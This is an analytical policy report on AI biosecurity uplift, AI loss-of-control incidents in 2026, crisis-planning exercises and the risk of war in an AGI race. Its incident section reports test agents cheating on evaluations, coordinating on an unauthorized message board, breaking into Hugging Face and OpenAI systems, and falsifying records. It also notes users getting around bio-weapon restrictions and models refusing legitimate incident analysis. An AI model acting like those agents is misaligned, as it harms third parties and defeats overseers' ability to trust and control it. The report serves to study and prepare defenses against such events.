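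Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, presents skeptics' long-standing argument that information is not enough to build a biological weapon without advanced knowledge, specialized equipment and biological materials that are hard to get. The trial offers them some support. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn a manual technique better by watching someone do it.

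But bad advice may have held the AI group back as much as lack of practical skill did. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) found that the mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong answers, including on which materials to use, where a 2026 model gave the right ones. If bad advice did hold the group back, part of the barrier that skeptics attribute to practical skill has already gone. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and warns against treating inexperience as a security strategy. The trial also gives this view some support, because more than half of the participants without AI taught themselves to grow cells, far more than the trial's designers expected.

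These two replies come largely from one organization, SecureBio, which exists to prevent such attacks and whose staff also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues. Correct advice in a transcript doesn't show that a novice could carry it out in a lab, and testing that would require repeating the trial with newer models. A lack of practical skill probably still stops most novices. How many it stops is much less certain than it seemed in February 2026, and a result from mid-2025 is a weak guide to models released since.

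Novices may also be a less immediate risk than organizations with laboratories and trained staff. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Digi24, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise instead of replacing it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its models for potentially dangerous work on viruses or toxins. Some found ways around the restrictions after the system blocked them. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so these cases are hard to interpret. In India, police investigated a suspected plot whose members had consulted chatbots about a toxin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

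### How developers decide without proof

AI companies have restricted their models without waiting for trials to show harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **Known weapons.** The model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
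- **Novel weapons.** The model can stand in for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The damage in question is on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) placed its newest model, Mythos 5.1, above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". The company had already called the second judgment "much less clear" in June, when it wrote that the previous Mythos model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In May, it had also reworded the novel-weapon threshold, which it said was to track the threat better. Outsiders can check little of this. MCNAIR, in a review of the public evidence, points out that the finding depends heavily on evaluations that people have to carry out.

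OpenAI based its rating on similar reasoning. Its "High" level for biology covers models that could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. In July 2025, the company began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It has treated later flagship models the same way.

These decisions are consistent with the trial because researchers and developers are answering different questions. Researchers ask whether the data rule out the possibility that AI makes no difference, while a developer asks whether they rule out serious harm. With nine successes among 153 people, the data rule out neither, so a trial can find no significant effect and a company can restrict its model in response to the same evidence. Anthropic took a similar approach in May 2025, when it could not rule out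 dangerous uplift from Claude Opus 4 and released it under stricter safeguards. Anthropic describes its policy as a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a level of capability triggers protections before anyone has been harmed.

Assessments also differ in what they compare AI with. Hong and colleagues compared it with today's internet. Anthropic's novel-weapon threshold gives the example of a world with only 2023's AI models, and OpenAI uses the tools of 2021. A model could therefore cross a company's threshold without giving novices much more help than older models already do.

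The two possible errors also have very unequal costs. If AI multiplied the earlier yearly risk of 0.2% by 1.4, it would add 0.08 percentage points. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage (another invented figure), that added risk amounts to an expected loss of $800 million a year. Safeguards that removed the added risk for less than that would pay for themselves, although a trial of this size would probably miss an increase that small. Egan, Michaels and Withers make the related point in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* that waiting for full evidence fails when the remedies take time to build.

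This precautionary reasoning could justify almost any restriction, because nobody can ever rule out harm completely. According to MIT Technology Review, quite a few scientists think current measures are enough. Precaution is easiest to defend when a restriction imposes little burden and someone has stated in advance what evidence would justify lifting it.

### Remedies, and what open-weight models do to them

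ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis with nine layers of defense. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it mostly can't stop a state program, which other countries have to deter. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra also argues for layered defenses, with room for legitimate research.

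The first layer is the model itself. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has promised to keep these protections whatever its competitors do. They make it harder to get help, but they don't reliably prevent it. Nearly 90% of the participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite the safeguards of the time. Classifiers also protect only the conversations they screen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers did not cover the platforms where about 50,000 people gave feedback on its models.

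Vetted access addresses the problem that a biologist developing a vaccine asks many of the questions an attacker would ask. Anthropic offers the same model as Fable 5.1, which anyone can use and which blocks risky biology, and as Mythos 5.1, which relaxes those blocks for people and organizations the company has verified. This protects well against an unknown novice but poorly against the trained researcher with a laboratory who worries Lentzos, because that researcher is the most likely to pass the check.

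Neither remedy works once a model's weights are released. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's classifiers, train away its refusals and use it where no company is watching, and the developer cannot recall it. Model safeguards therefore delay misuse roughly until open-weight models reach the same ability. A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to undo, though a skilled user may be able to put it back. Limits aimed at the largest general models would not cover specialized biology models, which can be small and cheap to run. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used such models to design 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria and not people.

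Screening DNA orders protects the second barrier, access to materials, and works the same way whichever AI model the buyer has used. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who is buying. The United States recently imposed new rules on such orders, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to an article in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Screening fails if a buyer can find a seller who doesn't do it. It may also miss a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble any known one, so screeners also need to judge what a sequence would do. Better AI could help buyers evade screening, and it could help companies catch them. On present evidence, screening is the best use of any additional money the government spends on stopping novices, because AI has done little to make materials easier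 to get.

Public-health defenses are needed when every other safeguard has failed. Early detection, vaccines and treatments reduce the damage from an attack by a novice or a state. They are equally useful against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so they are worth paying for even if AI uplift turns out to be small. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million promised by OpenAI and Anthropic, is meant both to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Open-weight models may help with public-health defense, since any hospital or university can use them. But AI speeds up vaccine design far more than the trials, manufacturing and delivery that follow, and a contagious disease would spread in the meantime. The U.S. government can build capacity for those later steps only in advance, ideally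 while the most capable models still run on their developers' own computers.

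## Preparing for AI systems that act outside human control

In the fourth of Mitre's problems, an AI system does harm while pursuing something nobody asked for. Unlike a weapon, it doesn't need a person who wants to use it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at American companies broke into other organizations' computers, though nobody at those companies intended it. The known damage was limited, but the cases show how little officials might know in the first days of a more harmful incident.

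### Accident, misuse, misalignment and loss of control

In an accident, a fault or a wrong setting causes harm that nobody wanted, as when someone connects a test meant for a simulated network to a real one. In misuse, a person directs the system to do harm. In misalignment, the harm comes from the system's own unintended aims. Any of these causes can produce loss of control, a condition in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. A criminal who releases a self-copying AI agent and then can't recall it has both misused the agent and lost control of it.

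Published definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, counts any event in which AI systems operate outside human control and in ways that developers or users did not intend. This would include an agent that was outside human control for only a weekend. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a stricter definition, from the International AI Safety Report, and distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades severity in levels, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

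Depending on the definition, a message to the White House that "control has been lost" could mean that a company needs to stop a test or that the president has to consider disconnecting much of the country. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that neither governments nor companies had clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

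### The incidents of 2026

The best-documented case is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software, and had reduced their safeguards for the purpose. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on a message board nobody had authorized, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.)

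The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the required way. Some had found another way to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows they expected an automatic grader to read their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that grader worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

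The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models or datasets. The following week, agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says its products and customers' data were unaffected.

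There were warnings before the break-in. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but that version includes improvements based on what OpenAI learned from the incident.

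Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during tests with faulty settings. The faulty settings suggest an accident, but an investigator would still want to know whether the models had signs that the targets were real and continued anyway. In another case, involving a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, the government learned of the incident only after a delay. Such a delay can do more harm than the intrusion, because a government can't warn its other agencies or check their networks for the same activity until it knows about the incident.

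Some security specialists see little new in the attack. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its techniques were not, and recommends familiar remedies such as narrow permissions and credentials that expire quickly. This is sound advice for companies that could be attacked as Hugging Face was, but it has less bearing on how readily the agents joined in, which is the part that should worry a government. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% soon took part, although their reasoning often described the activity as out of bounds. A few refused and left. One participant held back until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, then treated the message as authorization.

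### Who did it, and why

Hugging Face first described the attack publicly on July 16, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before it knew the source. It correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The company used AI to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days, but it could not identify the attacker's model. It supposed that the attacker was using either an unrestricted open-weight model or a commercial model with its safeguards disabled, and it reported the attack to law enforcement.

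OpenAI used its own records to trace the attack to its agents. An alert on July 19 led the company to the agents' activity, and on July 20 it connected that activity to Hugging Face, nine days after the agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. A victim's records can show that a machine carried out an attack and how, but they may not show whose machine it was or whether anyone wanted the result. To find that out, investigators need the instructions the system received and its reasoning, and the developer may be the only one who has them.

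| Evidence | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A person's instructions ask for the harm | Misuse | The person may have used a stolen account |
| Staff find a wrong setting, and the harm stops when they correct it | Accident | The setting may only have given a misaligned system its opportunity |
| The system's reasoning notes that an action is forbidden, and the action follows | Misalignment | The records may be incomplete or altered |
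| Activity resumes from other computers after a shutdown | Loss of control | A human attacker may be restarting it |

The Hugging Face case fits both the second and third rows. OpenAI had set impossible tasks and left its monitoring off, and the agents' reasoning shows that many recognized the boundary and crossed it. An official who used only one label would miss some of the problems that need fixing. In a crisis, the evidence in the last row is likely to come first because victims can collect it without the developer's help, but it is also the easiest for a hostile state to fake.

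Explaining why a system acted takes longer than finding its owner. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 agent records, but could not run the model behind most of the activity. Agents had falsified entries in at least 7% of the records, apparently as small experiments. The investigators had so much material that they relied on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read it. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them but could not rule it out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete records, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar earlier behavior. A government that wants this access during an emergency should arrange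 it with the companies beforehand.

The commercial models Hugging Face first tried for the investigation refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish someone analyzing an attack from someone launching one. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, and now advises other defenders to have such a model tested and ready.

### What 10 runs in 122 can show

AISI, the British government's testing body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, so about 8% of runs included at least one. With so few cases, the true rate under the same conditions could be anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%.

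Neither figure measures how often an AI system oversteps when someone asks it to book a flight or fix a spreadsheet. Testers choose conditions that are likely to reveal bad behavior, and OpenAI's data show how much conditions affect behavior. Its July test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). OpenAI later found that the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. If a hundredfold reduction also applied to AISI's result, the rate would fall from 8% to 0.08%, but it would still be a rate for difficult test tasks.

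Even a very low rate of unsanctioned actions can produce incidents when usage is high. If an agent takes a serious unsanctioned action once in a million ordinary tasks, and companies run ten million tasks a day (both figures are invented), there would be ten incidents a day. Tests can also understate the danger because models may behave differently when tested, as Somani and colleagues point out. AISI's count is good evidence that the behavior occurs, and repeating the same test on new models would show whether it is becoming more common. Estimating the rate in ordinary use would require sampling records of that use, which the companies hold.

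### How far this is from lasting loss of control

OpenAI ended the July incident by stopping its own test runs and quarantining the main model's weights. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, and the company reported no copy of the weights outside its control. The attack had already slowed on July 12, partly because the runs of its main coordinators had finished. The incident was a loss-of-control event under Vermeer's definition while it lasted, but not under the stricter definition, because OpenAI regained control without great effort or expense.

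An AI system would stay outside human control only if it ran on computers its developers couldn't reach or switch off, and kept running while people tried to remove it. For the extreme case, Vermeer adds that the system would also need deep access to physical infrastructure, the ability to survive without people to maintain it, and goals that led it to threaten people on a large scale. The 2026 incidents show agents breaking into systems and cooperating without permission, but not keeping themselves running for months or operating a power station.

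Agents reached the system that managed OpenAI's test environments, and a more capable model might have used that access to avoid the shutdown. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said its models were reaching a level that could allow real loss of control. It expects other companies' models, including open-weight ones, to match them soon. If an open-weight model behaves this way on computers its developer doesn't control, there may be no company that can stop it.

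Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more alarmed. They argue that if an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs escaped control, it could end up ruling every state, including the one that built it. Their conclusion depends on whether superintelligence arrives and what it would want, and the July attack can't settle either question. Even for officials who don't accept this view, a response plan is worth having for the smaller incidents alone.

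### Rehearsing the crisis in two hours

Starting in the spring of 2025, RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, each time with different participants. It is part of the Day After AGI series, in which participants play the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level body that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser. Each run takes two hours and requires no preparation, so busy officials can attend.

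In the first turn, the committee learns of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The participants discuss possible culprits, choose objectives and recommend actions to the president.

The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories. They do not communicate, and their motives are unknown. The committee reviews its first decisions and recommends new ones. Notetakers record what participants wanted to know, what they wished they could do and which plans they lacked.

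The scenario's week of uncertainty looks realistic, given that nine days passed in July before OpenAI identified its agents. It may even be optimistic, because OpenAI was willing to admit that the agents were its own, and a foreign military laboratory might not be.

### Responses that exclude one another

In all four runs, the response depended on who the participants thought was responsible. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to move forces quickly to prevent a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help locking down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

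| Measure | If China did it | If terrorists did it | If it is a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobilize forces near Taiwan | Deters a further attack | Drives away a partner | Drives away a necessary partner |
| Share details of the attack with Beijing | Reveals American weaknesses | Helps find the culprits | Helps stop the spread |
| Isolate data centers that may be compromised | Useful | Useful | Useful |
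| Strengthen defenses around infrastructure and military command | Useful | Useful | Useful |

The committee's most urgent question is whether China is behind the attack, because the two upper rows show that working with China is the right response to both terrorists and a rogue AI. The committee might be able to answer that question long before it can identify the culprit.

Suppose analysts initially estimate a 50% chance that China is responsible for an attack on American networks, a 40% chance that terrorists are and a 10% chance that a rogue AI is. They then learn that the attack has damaged Chinese networks just as badly. They think the chance of this happening would be 10% if China were responsible, 30% if terrorists were and 90% if a rogue AI were. All these figures are invented. Multiplying each initial estimate by the matching likelihood gives 0.05, 0.12 and 0.09, which sum to 0.26.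 Dividing each by that sum gives updated probabilities of about 19% for China, 46% for terrorists and 35% for a rogue AI. The analysts still don't know who is responsible, but there is now about a four in five chance that mobilizing against China would be the wrong response.

A 19% chance of a Chinese attack is still too high to ignore, and a China that had nothing to do with the attack might take advantage of the confusion. Participants therefore asked for flexible ways to deter other states while the country dealt with the attack. They also wanted a back channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI, set up before any crisis. (The two governments announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026.)

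The measures in the lower half of the table help no matter who is behind the attack, which is why RAND calls them no-regret responses. Participants also wanted plans to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Even no-regret measures can cause harm. For example, isolating a data center might cut off a hospital that depends on it, so someone needs to check beforehand what would fail.

### What the committee did not have

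Participants in every run wanted to shut down the machines at greatest risk without shutting down everything, and doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were vulnerable, or in what order to disconnect them. With no better guide, they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. Companies, some of them foreign, make and operate most of the machines, so the government would need their cooperation within hours.

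Some participants proposed building physical shutdown switches into robots and vehicles. After the July incidents, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) called for a kill switch for AI models. Either kind of switch would be useful while someone still controls the hardware it acts on. A switch at OpenAI would have been enough in July, but it couldn't stop a copy of the weights on a computer in another country. Participants in two of the runs also raised concerns about security and civil rights. If the government could stop every delivery robot in a city, an intruder might find a way to do it too.

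The committee also lacked a team that could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, work out where it came from and judge whether the attack was deliberate. Most people with these skills work for AI companies, so some participants suggested a standing partnership with those companies. But a company may be investigating its own product, and in July OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the independent report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. A government team would need its own right to see the records.

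In one run, participants pointed out that a rogue AI would probably have compromised the phone and data networks they planned to use to organize the response. In the July attack, the agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging, which makes this worry more concrete. A separate communication system is cheap to set up in advance but very hard to improvise. Participants also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, which cost far more.

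Two groups discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about what people should do. Some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would smash equipment needed for the recovery. Participants also asked for new rules of engagement, which tell forces when and how they may act, because existing rules did not anticipate an opponent that exists mainly as software. In all the runs, at least some participants wanted a plan to keep developing defensive AI during the attack because they thought people alone would be too slow.

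### How much four runs can show

The participant table adds up to 50 people, 33 of them analysts from RAND or other research organizations. In the third run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts and only one came from government, while all the players in the fourth were current and former officials. RAND chose people for their experience or interest in AI policy, so the players may have taken a rogue AI more seriously than an average cabinet would.

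Four groups are too few to show much, even if they all ask for the same capability. That result would be compatible with only about half of all such groups asking for it, even if the four were a random sample. They were not, and RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

RAND invented the scenario to explore loss of control, so it isn't evidence of how likely a rogue AI is or whether isolating data centers would stop one. RAND prepared both turns beforehand, so participants could not learn whether a different first decision would have led to a better second week. The crisis is also sudden, while the Institute for Security and Technology thinks loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over more and more decisions. In that case, it may not be obvious when to convene the committee.

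The exercise is good at exposing missing information and missing plans. An agency could learn more from it by changing one thing at a time. For example, half the groups could receive a reliable attribution after 24 hours and half after a week, with everything else kept the same. If their decisions hardly differed, faster attribution would matter less than participants thought. The true culprit should vary too, or players will soon learn that it is always the AI. RAND plans some runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly and others in which infrastructure is better protected. Girven, writing for the RAND center behind the series, says it will eventually combine the lessons of different scenarios.

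### Contingency plans

Joel Predd, Mitre's co-author on the five problems, argued in a 2025 working paper for contingency plans for AGI. RAND cites the paper for the view that American policy is more likely to develop in response to crises than through laws passed in advance. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) adds that some measures that now seem infeasible or unnecessary will look obvious in hindsight. Planning gives officials time to work out such measures and find their flaws. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* says the need to develop crisis tools long before a crisis is a common finding across RAND's research.

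A usable plan specifies what evidence triggers each action and who may order it. OpenAI wrote a rule of this kind after July. For its most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which makes sense because a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse.

The same reasoning applies to larger actions. An action is worth taking if the probability that the danger is real, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds its cost. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and might prevent $50 million of damage, the pause is justified when the probability of real danger is above 0.2%. If disconnecting a region's industrial control systems costs $5 billion and might prevent $50 billion of damage, the threshold is 10%. These figures are invented, but they show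 why a plan should have several stages, with cheap measures taken on weak evidence and drastic ones only on strong evidence.

The early stages should not wait for attribution. A rogue AI that started on ten computers and doubled the number every day (again an invented rate) would occupy 40 after two days and 5,120 after nine, the time it took to trace the July attack. A frontier model needs powerful servers, which would slow its spread and give investigators fewer places to look. Still, if the plan lets officials isolate affected machines before they know who is responsible, they can act while few machines are affected.

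Early reporting depends on the companies. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI risks and incidents, along with protected channels for employees to raise concerns. The Medicare case supports mandatory reporting, and the experience of the OpenAI team that noticed trouble in May supports clearer rules for passing warnings upward. If a report doesn't reach someone with the authority to act on it, it can only help the inquiry afterwards.

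### If containment fails

Vermeer examined three extreme measures that the United States could in theory take alone, at short notice and with global reach. The first is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damage the electronics an AI runs on. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Data center buildings may shield the equipment inside, but the pulses would badly damage the power grid that people need. The detonations would also look like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate.

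The second measure is to shut down the global internet. This could slow an AI's spread and make it harder for copies to coordinate, but the network has so many alternative routes that some of it would probably survive. Society also depends on the internet for essential services. The third measure is to release a specialized AI that hunts the rogue one or competes with it for computing resources. This would do less collateral damage if it worked, but nobody has shown that it would work, and the specialized AI could also escape control.

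Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has already spread around the world, and that preventing such a spread matters most. His study deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, which are the ones that can work in the first days. The government should therefore find out now which data centers could run a frontier model, who can switch each one off, and what else would stop working as a result.

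## Judging whether the race itself could cause a war

The last of Mitre's five problems, instability, could begin before AGI exists. A government that expects a rival to gain lasting dominance may decide to strike while it still can, even if it is wrong. Fearon's argument that well-protected nuclear forces would survive AGI is therefore only partly reassuring. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

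A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining a future capability, whereas a preemptive attack, which the law sometimes allows, is meant to strike before a rival's imminent attack. In the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists what a preventive attack might target: data centers, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. The means range from missiles and assassination to sabotage that the victim may never notice. Data centers are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

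Governments have sometimes weighed preventive attacks and held back. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. Mueller cites Japan, which did attack in 1941, starting a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the race to AGI might feel a similar desperation.

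### When an attack looks worthwhile

An attack looks worthwhile to a government when

q × e × L > C

Here q is the government's estimate of the chance that its rival will come to dominate it, e is the chance that an attack would prevent this, L is the loss from being dominated, and C is the loss from attacking, including from retaliation. Suppose e = 0.3, L = 100 and C = 10, which are invented numbers. If q is 0.2, the expected benefit of attacking (q × e × L) is 6, which is less than C, so the government does not attack. If q is 0.5, the benefit is 15, so it attacks. The benefit equals C when q is one in three.

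The rival's program can be identical in those two cases. Suppose the true chance of domination is 2%. The attack then prevents an expected loss of only 0.6 but causes a loss of 10, so a government that attacked because it believed the chance was 50% has started a war that makes no sense even by its own values.

The table starts from the dangerous case, with q at 0.5, and changes one term at a time.

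| Policy of the threatened state | Term it moves | Benefit against cost | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread AI work over more sites, with backups | e falls to 0.15 | 7.5 against 10 | No |
| Make retaliation more credible | C rises to 20 | 15 against 20 | No |
| Show that no bid for dominance is under way | q falls to 0.25 | 7.5 against 10 | No |
| Guarantee the rival a share of the gains | L falls to 50 | 7.5 against 10 | No |
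| Boast that AGI will bring lasting supremacy | q rises to 0.8 | 24 against 10 | Yes |

Real policies usually change more than one term, and their timing matters too. If a state announces that it will harden its data centers over two years, e might be 0.3 today and 0.1 when the work is finished. The benefit of attacking would then fall from 15 to 5, which gives the rival a reason to attack before the work is done. It is also easy to overestimate e, because an attack that destroys a data center and delays the project by a year prevents domination only if something else changes during that year.

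RAND's main study of the subject in 2025 was a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which sets out the variables that shape the pressure to attack first. The newsletter Import AI's summary was that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It added that advisers could raise the danger just by explaining to governments how powerful AI might become. Keeping officials ignorant is a poor remedy, because they would then learn about it in a crisis. But an adviser can explain what AI may do without promising that the first country to build it will rule the others.

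Burdette and Mueller think AI probably won't cause a major war, a view they set out with two colleagues in the 2025 article "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't".

### What China and the United States might believe

For now, Chinese leaders probably put q fairly low. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that Beijing may be content to be a fast follower, letting American companies get there first, copying what those companies learn and putting it to better use. A country with that plan has little reason to bomb the laboratories it spies on. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

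This could change quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that China will probably follow American projects closely and that American security probably isn't good enough to stop it. If so, Chinese estimates of American progress should be fairly accurate, and a real American bid for dominance would alarm Beijing early. But the paper also says that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. Leaders who share that doubt might dismiss the evidence for years and then suddenly change their minds, when little time remains for anything but drastic action.

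American rhetoric affects the same estimate. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such a race is self-defeating. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A rival that shares these assumptions must treat an American lead as a threat to its survival. Rejecting the first assumption avoids this conclusion but also removes the main reason to race.

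The United States could also be tempted to attack. At least one American analyst has urged the government to consider strikes on Chinese data centers if China makes a surprise breakthrough. Mueller adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to keep others from getting it. An assessor therefore needs to estimate q, e, L and C separately for each side, and should expect the values to change as the lead changes.

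### Does speed make the race safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage give opposite answers in the same RAND volume. Kreps thinks the danger is greatest in the long period before AGI arrives, when everyone knows something important is coming but nobody can tell how close a rival is. She builds on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, especially when they can't tell defense from offense. She argues that the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba from 1945 to 1962 partly because each was so uncertain about the other. AI could be worse, because its progress happens in code and private data centers and can't be counted the way missiles can.

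On this view, the dangerous period would be shorter if AGI arrived quickly and visibly. Kreps also expects AGI itself to help, because governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or where sanctions might lead. Governments that used similar simulations might at least agree on the likely consequences. She concedes that such systems could also compound bad assumptions, especially if leaders treated their output as neutral truth.

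Brundage thinks the danger comes from speed. He points out that AI companies used to hold back new models for months, but by 2025 often gave outside testers only days or weeks. Three leading companies also stated in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. He expects states to cut back on safety in the same way. The Cold War became somewhat stable only after years of work on deterrence theory, military contacts and confidence-building measures. With AI, the balance might shift within weeks or months, or leaders might believe it had.

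He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. Mueller, by contrast, considers the historical evidence strong that wars do not start by accident. That evidence comes from wars in which people gave the orders, so it is less reassuring about forces that respond at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues note that a state losing ground might find automated nuclear decisions attractive, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

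The dispute is partly about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Brundage's timeline would leave no long period of ambiguity to shorten, whereas Kreps's would give governments more time to adapt than he fears. Brundage also thought AI would probably be superhuman in almost all aspects of coding and math by the end of 2025, which was premature, judging by METR's time horizons from the following month.

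A faster approach to AGI shortens the period of danger but may raise the risk of war in each year. Suppose that a slow approach takes 20 years with a 1% chance of war each year, and a fast one takes five years. The slow approach carries an 18% chance of war in total. The fast one is safer if its yearly risk is 3% (14% in total) and more dangerous if it is 5% (23%). With these invented figures, the fast approach is safer only if its yearly risk is less than about four times that of the slow one. The calculation assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, which would be wrong if the winner then attacked to keep its monopoly.

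According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. A clear view of a rival's progress would calm a government if its fears were unfounded and alarm it further if they were justified.

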